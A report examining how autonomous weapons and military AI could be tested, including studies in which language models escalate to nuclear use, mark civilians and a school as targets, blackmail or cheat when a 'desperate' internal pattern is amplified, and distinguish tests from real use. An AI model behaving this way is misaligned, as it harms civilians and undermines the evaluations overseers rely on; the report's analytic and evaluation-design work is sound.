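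The trial could use a noninferiority test, which is designed to show that one option is not worse than another by more than a stated margin. Suppose that soldiers wrongly attack in 5% of encounters with people they should spare, and that the army will accept a machine only if its rate is less than one percentage point higher. The number of encounters needed in each group is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

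Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and d is the margin. For 97.5% one-sided confidence, z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of passing a machine that is worse by the full margin to 2.5%. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, which gives a machine that is exactly as good as the soldiers an 80% chance of passing. Putting in 0.05 for both error rates gives:

n = 7.849 × (0.0475 + 0.0475) / 0.0001 ≈ 7,457

Each group would make about 373 errors. If the soldiers made exactly that many, the machine could make up to 394 and still pass. A smaller margin would require a much larger trial.

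| Error rate of both groups | Margin | Encounters in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 1,865 |
| 5% | 1 point | 7,457 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 29,826 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 38,852 |

Passing this test would not show that the machine is more humane than soldiers. If soldiers have a 5% error rate, a machine with a 5.5% rate is within the margin but would make 500 more wrongful attacks in 100,000 encounters. To support Arkin's claim, the trial has to show that the machine's error rate is lower than the soldiers'. If the true rates are 4% for the machine and 5% for soldiers, showing this takes about 6,743 encounters in each group at the same confidence and power.

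The machine must also pass a second test on the threats it fails to stop. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a machine as good as soldiers on both measures would pass both tests only 64% of the time. Raising the power of each test to 90% increases this to 81%, but the first test then requires 9,983 encounters in each group.

These numbers hold only if encounters are independent, which is unrealistic because some soldiers are more careful than others. If each soldier faces 50 encounters, and results from the same soldier have a correlation of 0.05, the human group must be 3.45 times as large. The basic trial would then need about 25,700 human encounters and 515 soldiers. Using the same scenes for both groups saves some effort, since a scene that is hard for soldiers may also be hard for the machine.

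Mistakes in the answer key favour the machine if it is worse than the soldiers. Suppose the machine's true error rate is 1.2 points higher, so it should fail. If the key is wrong in a random 10% of scenes, the measured difference shrinks to 0.96 points, which is inside the margin. Careless scoring makes a claim harder to prove in most experiments, but can make it easier in a noninferiority test. The army should therefore not let the weapon's maker write the answer key.

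### What a simulator leaves out

Soldiers in a simulator are safe and rested and have not just lost a friend, so they may behave better there than in war. A simulator trial comparing them with a machine could therefore favour the wrong one. Suppose the soldiers' error rate is 5% in the simulator and 8% after months of combat, while the machine's is 6.5% in both. The machine would fail the trial even though it would make fewer wrongful attacks than the soldiers in war.

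The bias can also go the other way. Some soldiers may shoot more readily when the people on the screen are not real. A machine can also perform worse in combat, when an enemy jams its sensors or learns to deceive it. If its error rate rose to 10%, it would do more harm than the soldiers, whatever the simulator had shown.

Testers can reproduce some of the strain of war. They could repeat the trial after soldiers have been awake for 24 hours and measure how quickly errors increase. They could also include long periods in which nothing happens, because a Patriot operator spends hours bored rather than facing 50 encounters in an afternoon, as in a trial. But they cannot ethically reproduce the grief of losing a friend. Any estimate of how soldiers behave in war will therefore always depend partly on assumptions, and the trial report should show how the result changes under different ones.

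### When a score looks like moral approval

A high ethics score could make a weapon seem morally acceptable when it has only passed a set of simulated scenarios. A minister might tell parliament that a drone had reached "ethical level 8", and few people would ask which civilians the test included. The score is also irrelevant to the objection that machines should never decide to kill. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, holds this view and in August 2026 called the idea of machines making that decision "morally repugnant".

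DARPA's closest reply is that ASIMOV is not creating a formal standard. Klausutis said the programme's early work would help researchers refine their goals and identify the next questions. A group of advisers also reviews the programme's ethical, legal and social implications. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it gives little assurance about how others will use the scores. DARPA said in its call for proposals that future programmes could turn the work into a formal standard, and that quantitative standards would be critical to "wider acceptance of autonomy".

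The better defence is that measurement can also produce evidence against a weapon. REBAR's quadcopter completed its missions, and an army that saw only that result might have flown it over a town. The finding about bystanders was useful because it identified a specific failure and a place where nobody should use the drone, neither of which a single readiness level would have shown.

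## Language models: the 2026 dispute over weapons and the evidence on restraint

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its language model, Claude, to run fully autonomous weapons. A language model is software that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, and current models can also interpret images and operate other software. Anthropic said that no such model was reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. The Pentagon rejected the limit and in March declared the company a supply-chain risk. Both sides argued about reliability, but neither offered much test evidence.

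### What each side said

Anthropic's chief executive ruled out two uses of Claude in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026): mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely". He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but he argued that current models would put troops and civilians at risk and could not match the judgement of professional soldiers. He said the department had not accepted his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. He gave no error rates or test results.

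The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, defended this position on CNBC in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, so the department and its suppliers could not rely on the company for work they had to do. Under Directive 3000.09, the Under Secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so Michael was well placed to say how reliable a language model would have to be. His quoted remarks did not include a figure.

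Amodei's two limits were narrower than the restrictions Michael described. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's rules of 8 October bar customers from using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software. Michael may therefore have been objecting partly to restrictions Anthropic announced after the dispute began.

Anthropic also feared that a model would attack the wrong target, while the government feared that it would refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government pointed in court to an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers, and to a potential operation that Anthropic had called a breach of its terms of use. Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

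Both failures matter in a weapon, but a few refusals don't give a refusal rate without a count of the tasks Claude completed. The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks collapsed, which suggests that it found the model useful. That is weak evidence that the model would be reliable in a weapon, because an analyst can check a summary before anyone acts on it.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, thinks the dispute was needless. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, he agreed that language models were not ready for autonomous weapons and found it hard to imagine one passing the Pentagon's review. But he said the Pentagon had not, as far as he knew, asked for such a weapon. A model that runs only in a remote data centre would also be a poor fit, because an autonomous weapon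 usually has to work without a data link.

OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon can accept some version of this limit. Its dispute with Anthropic may have been more about surveillance, the exact wording of the contract, or who decides when a use is lawful.

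### The legal position

On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions, winning one case and losing the other.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" compromises a system | "Any person" sabotages or otherwise manipulates a product |
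| Ruling | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Result | Unlawful, and permanently blocked | Upheld, and still in force |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court did not reject the California ruling, because the second law is broader and does not require hostile intent. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

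On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

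Neither ruling establishes whether Claude could safely control a weapon. To judge that, a tester would have to know how often the model fails. The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

### Writing software for a drone

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) tested whether models could write code to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. The vehicle was already marked in the first camera frame, so the test didn't cover the choice of target. In each trial, a model had 12 launches and could revise its code after each one. Each model had five trials in each of nine settings, for a total of 540 launches.

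The best model, Claude Opus 5, hit a brightly coloured parked car on 80% of launches and a moving one on 47%. Its success rate fell to 8% when the vehicle's colours blended into the background, and no model could consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, surrounded by decoys or trying to escape. Across all nine settings, Opus 5 hit the target on 20% of launches. These 540 launches amount to far fewer than 540 independent tests, because launches in the same trial used successive versions of the same code.

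The results support Amodei's caution only indirectly, since a model that writes guidance software doesn't have to be aboard the weapon. Engineers can freeze the finished program and test it like any other guidance software. A language model that chooses targets during a mission is much harder to test, because it produces a new response to each situation. Anthropic also measured only whether the models could do the work, not whether they would refuse an unlawful order.

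### Language models in war games

Researchers first tested the restraint of language models in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model play all eight countries in a fictional world for 14 turns in each run. On each turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base) ten times each in three opening situations: a neutral world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

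All five models escalated at times, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. GPT-4-Base was the most violent, but it lacked the additional training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid harm, so its results are weak evidence of how the products most people use would behave.

The researchers scored escalation by giving each action points. Posturing, such as a show of military strength, earned 4 points and a nuclear attack 60, so 15 acts of posturing counted as much as one nuclear attack. The scores can show which models were more aggressive by this measure, but they depend heavily on those weights. The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better.

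In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, working in teams, play a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same game. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they were more aggressive in some respects, and their choices changed with the model and the instructions. When the researchers told a model to simulate a team's discussion, the simulated players were implausibly agreeable. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

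This last result is a problem for anyone who wants to use language models in place of soldiers in a trial, because a simulated group whose choices don't reflect its members' personalities cannot provide a human baseline. The experts' choices are also an imperfect baseline. Experts in a game may act differently from leaders in a crisis, and a choice that matches the experts' isn't necessarily lawful or wise.

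Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match.

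At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model surrendered. The rules may explain part of this, since nuclear threats are an expected move in a game about nuclear crises and losing has no consequences for a model. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have greatly overestimated its restraint.

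### From escalation to targets

Escalation and unlawful attacks are different failures, since a country can escalate a war by lawful means and a soldier can commit a war crime in a small skirmish. Direct tests of legal compliance have produced more reassuring results. In *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models requests that plainly violated the laws of war, and most refused them.

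Models do worse when nobody points out that an action is unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 crisis simulations and counted their attacks on civilian objects. All three made such attacks, with Llama averaging about 3.5 per simulation and Gemini about 0.9. The models also accepted more civilian harm later in a simulation than at the start, so a short test would have understated the harm they would accept.

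The most recent test, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), used images. Researchers built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, medics and ambulances, and placed almost 200 camera views around it. In one exercise, they asked models to mark targets in pictures from several kinds of drone. In another, a model reported whether it could see people, and whenever it reported that it could, the next image showed the aftermath of a strike. The third used real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. In February 2026, a US strike on the school killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

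The researchers tested 14 models from eight developers. According to NDTV, Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to plain requests about the drone images, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so in 79%. A response counts toward these figures whether it marked a tank or a medic, so they are not error rates. But models often made serious errors, marking civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and most continued the survey exercise after seeing casualties.

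The satellite exercise had a clearer measure of error. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains that a response counted as an error if its box covered the school or its point fell inside the building's outline. Opus 5.5 made this error in 22 of 32 trials (69%), according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. OpenAI's three models never made it when asked plainly.

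With 32 independent trials, a result of 69% would be consistent with a true rate from about half to just over four-fifths. If OpenAI's models also had 32 trials each, a result of zero would show, at 95% confidence, only that each model's true rate was below about 9%. Both calculations apply only to this school, because repeating the question measures how consistently a model responds to one place. To estimate how often a model marks schools in general, testers would need many schools beside many kinds of military site.

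Vals AI acknowledges that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the laws of war, or establish how well the models would work in a real weapon. The exercise is still good reason not to assume that these models will refuse such work. Anthropic called the results unacceptable, said it was building more safeguards, and repeated that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

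### Whether a language model is free of emotion

Arkin's case for more humane robots depends partly on designers leaving out fear and anger. This is easy with software that only sorts images into categories, but harder with a language model, which learns from text by people who were often frightened, angry or seeking revenge. The model can learn from this text how people escalate, even if nobody programs it to escalate.

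Research from 2026 suggests that models learn more than the vocabulary of emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions and recorded the model's internal activity. They found a distinctive pattern for each emotion, then strengthened some of the patterns. Strengthening "desperate" made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve properly, while strengthening "calm" had the opposite effect.

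In one respect, this is better evidence than the surveys of soldiers in Iraq, which could not show whether anger caused mistreatment, because researchers can change one internal pattern in a model and compare the results. The experiment doesn't show that Claude feels anything, but a civilian wrongly attacked by a machine is harmed whether or not the machine has feelings.

The finding weakens any claim that a machine is calm simply because it is a machine. Engineers could test whether patterns like desperation strengthen when a model is losing a simulated battle, and whether suppressing them reduces unlawful attacks. The published experiments involved office work and programming, so the effect on targeting is unknown.

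Most of this evidence has little bearing on the drones that armies already use. Horowitz describes a munition that flies to an area and checks whether each image shows a specified target, such as a Russian tank. Its classifier does not reason about deadlines or rivals. It can mistake a tractor for a tank, but testers can measure that error directly. The war games matter more for systems that advise commanders on whom to attack and when.

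### Why test results may not carry over

Small changes in instructions can produce large changes in behaviour. In the satellite exercise, one change to the task description raised the OpenAI models' rate of marking the school from zero to between 28% and 41%. Soldiers will describe tasks in many ways that testers never thought of, and an enemy may be able to influence what the model reads. Wording is therefore part of the operational profile, and testers need to vary it as deliberately as they vary weather.

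A second problem is that updates can make a certificate badly wrong within a year if it names only the product family. According to NDTV, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses about satellite images. Opus 5.5, released ten months later, did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%.

Vals AI's researchers link the change in Claude to a January 2026 rewrite of the document that sets out how it should behave. The new version no longer emphasised peacefulness. This explanation is plausible, but many other things changed between the two models, and Opus 5.5 may just be better at finding objects in images. Testers could separate the explanations by asking both models to mark harmless objects, such as car parks, and checking whether the difference remains.

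Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could tell test tasks from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model might therefore behave more carefully in a test than in service, or less carefully if it treats the people in a simulation as imaginary. Soldiers may also behave differently in a simulator than in war, but they always know which one they are in, whereas a model may mistake a test for real use or real use for a test.

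A fair trial comparing the model with soldiers, such as the noninferiority design, would therefore have to prevent the model from distinguishing the test from ordinary work. A partial solution is to run the model alongside real operations, give it the same information as the staff, and record its recommendations without acting on them. This would provide realistic inputs but could not show how the enemy would have responded to the model's choices.

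Commercial tests also leave out the people who use the models. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that developers mostly test models in controlled, static conditions, which reveal little about hierarchical organisations working under time pressure. For instance, a model might flag every doubtful target and still contribute to a wrongful attack if a tired officer has learned to ignore its warnings.

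### Testing systems that act for themselves

The Pentagon is already building command systems from language models. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and keeping a memory. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

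Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether current methods could support such a promise. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that these rest on eight assumptions, in four groups, and that AI agents weaken all eight.

| What testers usually assume | How agents undermine it | What testers could still try to show |
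|---|---|---|
| They can set bounds on what the system may do | An agent chooses its own sources and tools | The system works within a narrow mission and enforced limits |
| The system stays the same | Its memory grows, even without an update | Its results vary by a known amount, and someone checks for drift |
| Good parts make a good whole | Two agents can each produce a valid plan, and the plans conflict | The connections and the assembled system work |
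| An operator can supervise it | Agents act quickly and pass work to each other | Richard and colleagues left this for later research |

Small error rates also matter more when a task has many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a task that needs 50 correct steps only about 61% of the time. In practice the errors may not be independent, because each output becomes the input for the next step. An early mistake about which village a report refers to could make every later step wrong, however well the agent performs each one.

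Richard and colleagues therefore recommend judging an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as its final answer. An agent might correctly identify a rocket launcher after consulting a map that is five years out of date. It would pass a test of the answer alone, but relying on old maps could later lead it to attack a building that has since become a clinic.

They also propose turning some limits into rules that software enforces during operation, much as run-time assurance does in an aircraft. For example, the software could block any recommendation to strike within a set distance of a listed school. The block works regardless of how the agent reached its recommendation, but only if the list of schools is complete and the coordinates are right.

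Approval to field such a system would become an ongoing decision. Each approval would set a date or condition on which the evidence expires and name who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Suppose an approval lasts 90 days and each renewal requires 2,995 runs without a failure, enough to show 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence. Testers would need about 33 runs a day, which is manageable in simulation but would be far harder if each run needed a full command staff.

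These proposals come from a review of existing methods rather than trials of a command system, and several depend on immature methods. The largest gap concerns the assumptions about supervision, which Richard and colleagues identified but did not assess. They warn that an operator's presence does not guarantee effective oversight. Similarly, Horowitz worries more about senior leaders trusting AI advice too much than about rogue drones.

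The strike in Minab may be an example. According to IBTimes UK, Bloomberg reported in September that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had contributed to it, and that some staff had relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System to select targets. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon says its investigation is continuing. Vals AI's test doesn't show that Claude or any other language model chose the school. If Bloomberg's account is right, testers of a command system need to measure both how often the software makes a mistake like this and how often its users catch it.

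## Combat drones and field exercises as evidence of reliability

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no pilot was steering the drone and that its software was meant to choose the exact target. The Pentagon now wants to use combat performance to help decide which autonomous weapons to buy in large numbers. But even though investigators in this case had wreckage and computer code to examine, their published findings don't establish what the software was doing in the last seconds of the flight.

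### What the wreckage showed

In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times investigation, Kramer reported that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team had concluded that operators programmed the drone, a Molniya, which looks like a model aeroplane, to fly to a particular petrol station. According to them, its software was to pick the point of attack once it was close, most likely a propane tank, because its developers had trained it to recognise such tanks.

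| What investigators reported | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was steering by radio | The drones may have been flying to fixed coordinates |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | The drone could analyse images in flight | The computer may only have helped it navigate |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could follow landmarks | Finding the way is not the same as choosing a target |
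| Code for recognising certain types of target | The drone could choose a target itself | The published description comes from Ukrainian officials |

The missing antennas helped raise suspicion, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that they would not prove autonomous targeting on their own. The case depends mainly on the code. Ukrainian experts could read it because the module was unencrypted, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The Times independently confirmed part of the account. Its reporters photographed the modules inside two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia identified the modules as its product. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

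Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Her claim is narrower than saying the software chose a target on this flight. It is well established that drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia carried these computers, and some could probably select targets. It is much less certain that this one had already selected a propane tank when it hit the wall.

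This uncertainty affects how a tester would classify the deaths. The immediate fault was in navigation if the software had found a propane tank but the drone failed to steer round a building, and in recognition if the software mistook something on the wall for a tank. With either fault corrected, the drone might still have hit a propane tank at a civilian petrol station, which would count as a success in a test of target recognition. People chose the petrol station, and local officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its experimental drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres.

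### How the drones find their targets

So far, drones in Ukraine have used AI on a large scale only for terminal guidance, the last part of an attack. The pilot marks a target, such as a truck, on the drone's video. The software stores the target's appearance, looks for the closest match in each new frame, and steers the drone to keep that match in the centre. If jamming or a hill then cuts the video link, the drone can finish the attack without the pilot.

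Jamming is one of the main reasons for adding autonomy to drones. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Stepanenko (2025) described Russia and Ukraine as racing to build drones that could overcome jamming and depend less on human operators. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as still an aspiration, with human oversight remaining critical in decisions to attack.

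A drone that finds its own target must reach the right area without a pilot, possibly while the enemy is jamming satellite navigation. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that works out where it is by recognising patterns such as crossroads. A classifier then searches the video for the kinds of object it was trained on and scores each possible match. If a score is high enough, the software selects that object and starts tracking it.

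Terminal guidance and onboard recognition need different tests. With terminal guidance, the main software error is drifting from the marked target to something else, so each lock-on is one trial. With onboard recognition, every object the drone passes is another chance for error. If the classifier mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target and the errors are independent, a drone that flies past 500 civilian vehicles has a 39% chance of selecting at least one.

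A minicomputer found in a drone's wreckage does not show which targeting method the drone was using. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, discusses Nvidia Jetson modules in its account of Russia's Lancet drones. It also describes a Lancet that destroyed a German-made anti-aircraft gun in January 2026 after reconnaissance aircraft had sent the gun's coordinates, so target selection had begun well before the gun was in view of the Lancet's camera.

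Ukraine has tested drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. In August, Meduza wrote that no deaths from those attacks had been reported. The lack of reports is weak evidence of accuracy, because Ukrainian testers cannot inspect the sites afterwards to see what their drones hit.

### What a hit rate can hide

Kramer's article says self-targeting drones can hunt for objects with greater precision than a human pilot, but it gives no hit rate. A rate would mean little without its denominator. Suppose an army launches 100 drones. Thirty crash or get lost, 20 find nothing to attack, and 50 attack. Of those 50, 35 hit their targets, but five of those targets are civilian vehicles.

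| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often does an attack hit what the drone aimed at? | 35 of 50 | 70% |
| How often does a launched drone hit what it aimed at? | 35 of 100 | 35% |
| How often does a launched drone hit an enemy target? | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| How often does an attack hit a civilian vehicle? | 5 of 50 | 10% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 70%, but an officer deciding how many drones to bring needs to know the 30%. A lawyer needs to know the 10% and how many civilian vehicles the drones passed without attacking. If the army publishes only videos of explosions, the success rate will appear to be close to 100%.

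### Drones in the Mojave

Project Convergence is a series of US Army experiments with new equipment. The sixth took place at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, from 20 to 29 July 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, troops from five countries tried out more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit against an opposing force that could act freely.

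The Wall Street Journal reported many equipment failures. 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of that report, describes temperatures of about 43°C, overheated servers, and batteries that ran down and would not recharge. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over failing antennas. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett was supposed to keep an Anduril drone in the air, but the heat forced it to land. He said a gust of wind could also blow it into a hillside, and it lost its signal behind high ground.

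DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) identifies Bennett's drone as the Bolt-M, which can carry a warhead. The reporter spent four days at the exercise and heard similar complaints. Readers can use the two accounts to compare manufacturers' claims with soldiers' experience.

| Manufacturer's claim | At Fort Irwin | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anduril: the Bolt-M has a range of more than 12 miles | Bennett had flown it less than half that far | Units had to share the airspace |
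| Anduril: earlier tests covered hot and cold conditions | The drone overheated, especially when it hovered | The tests may not have combined heat, sun and long hovering |
| Theiss UAV Solutions: its drone usually takes off within three minutes | One took 10 minutes, after a long wait for its battery to charge | Theiss suggested old batteries, untrained soldiers or another company's radio parts |

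Anduril accepted that the Bolt-M had overheated. It told the Journal that improving performance in extreme conditions was now a priority, and told DefenseScoop that it was speeding up changes to the drone's cooling, software and operating procedures. The reply is reasonable, and finding such faults is a major purpose of exercises. But the overheating also means that earlier temperature tests had not shown that the drone could work in a desert in July, and US forces have often fought in deserts.

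How much soldiers can carry also affects reliability. On the first day, a team of scouts tried to take 11 batteries for a different drone, the Neros Archer, up to an observation post, but they were exhausted and settled on two. A reliability test with a full supply of charged batteries would therefore overstate how long that team could keep watch.

The Army kept the manufacturers out of the training area so soldiers would fight without their help. This made the exercise more realistic but made it harder to tell why a drone had failed. When a soldier reported a 30-second lag in a Teledyne drone, the company called the problem "suspect" and said operators had received very little training, though the soldier and the company could both be right.

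Digital logs would help to settle such disputes. The Army's test command compared soldiers' comments with logs, but it concentrated on a new command network. The soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said either that their drones were not connected to the network or that they did not know, whereas Anduril said the Bolt-M was. The Army also had observers record lessons about the drones, but their notes cannot replace a record of what the drone's computer was doing.

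### Few machine decisions to score

According to the Journal, soldiers flew their drones for no more than half their maximum endurance, partly to save batteries and avoid losing the drones. They used neither full autonomy nor AI assistance. DefenseScoop's slightly different account mentions drones that tracked targets automatically or returned by themselves after losing contact, and software that let one operator fly three at once. But soldiers still had to identify targets from the video and decide which to attack. For the Bolt-M, the military required a person to take part in every decision that used AI.

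The failures at Fort Irwin were therefore mostly equipment failures, which provide almost no evidence about how well a machine chooses targets. An Army spokesman said the exercise was meant to let particular units try out drones, not to fill the sky with autonomous weapons. Although no wrongful attacks occurred, neither sceptics nor manufacturers can use the exercise to show whether such weapons attack the wrong people.

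Equipment failures can still lead to bad decisions. When a hill cuts the link to a remotely piloted drone, the pilot loses control, but an autonomous weapon's software has to choose whether to continue, return or land, and a commander may no longer be able to cancel the attack. Soldiers also reported that jamming distorted their video until they flew the drones higher. A person may recognise a bad picture and wait, but a classifier may give a distorted image of a tractor a high score as a tank.

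Some aborted missions fit neither category. A group of five small drones had to turn back because three helicopters carrying senior officers had entered their airspace. Nothing was wrong with the drones, but leaving the flight out of the record would overstate how often such a group completes its mission on a busy battlefield.

Exercises could produce much better evidence about how well autonomous weapons select targets. This exercise ended with an assault on a mock town, where organisers could have placed role-players as farmers, medics and surrendering soldiers. Unarmed drones could have flown over the town while their software recorded what it would have attacked. The organisers would have known who and where everyone was, so they could have scored every choice.

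Winning an exercise is weaker evidence of reliability. When no real warheads explode, someone has to decide which attacks would have destroyed a vehicle, and the winner can depend on that person's scoring rules. In April 2026, American troops trained against Ukrainian drone operators in Germany. The Wall Street Journal said in a headline that Ukraine's drones had won, and a member of one of the American units then published his own version in Task & Purpose, *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters. Here's what really happened*.

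### Letting performance decide

Under Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's plan for an autonomous warfare command, officials will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to scale up. Orders for a drone would depend on these results rather than on its manufacturer's promises. These purchasing decisions do not by themselves replace the approvals required by Directive 3000.09.

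Realism is a strong argument for the rule. A few days in the desert revealed a weakness in the Bolt-M that remained after earlier tests. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott, who commanded the scouts, said that soldiers at Fort Irwin find "things that you didn't know in a testing environment". Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, said the exercise also let the Army check suppliers' claims.

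The rule could also speed up improvement. The Army's test command says that manufacturers fix software problems between events. Speed matters in a war because soldiers may die while they wait for a better drone. Senior officers at Fort Irwin said that drone technology and tactics were changing almost daily, so even a careful test from two years ago may not reflect how the enemy fights now.

Awarding orders to the drone that scores the most hits in a competition could reward luck. Suppose ten drone designs each hit their target half the time, and each gets ten shots. The best will score about 7.4 hits on average, and its manufacturer may win a large order for a drone no better than the others. Officials can avoid this by giving the winner a new set of trials and using only those results to estimate its hit rate.

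Combat records can also be incomplete. A crew may lose sight of its drone before impact and never learn what it hit, and crews may be more likely to report hits than misses. If 40 of 100 attacks hit, and crews report 90% of the hits but only 30% of the misses, the record will contain 36 hits and 18 misses, an apparent hit rate of 67% instead of 40%. If purchases depend on the record, manufacturers and units that like a particular drone will have even less reason to look for the missing reports.

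The most serious objection to testing in combat is that it endangers civilians. On a range, testers can use dummies for the 2,995 encounters needed to support a claim of fewer than one wrongful attack in 1,000. In the same number of combat encounters, if the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, they should expect about three wrongful attacks on real people. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and if that is true, the three people who died there on 6 July were killed in a weapons test.

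Combat is a good way to find out which motors, batteries and radios survive, but software's ability to recognise civilians should be tested before a weapon is used in combat. Officials could require each weapon to pass a target-selection test on a range before its combat results count towards a larger order.

### Why the cause of an error is hard to establish

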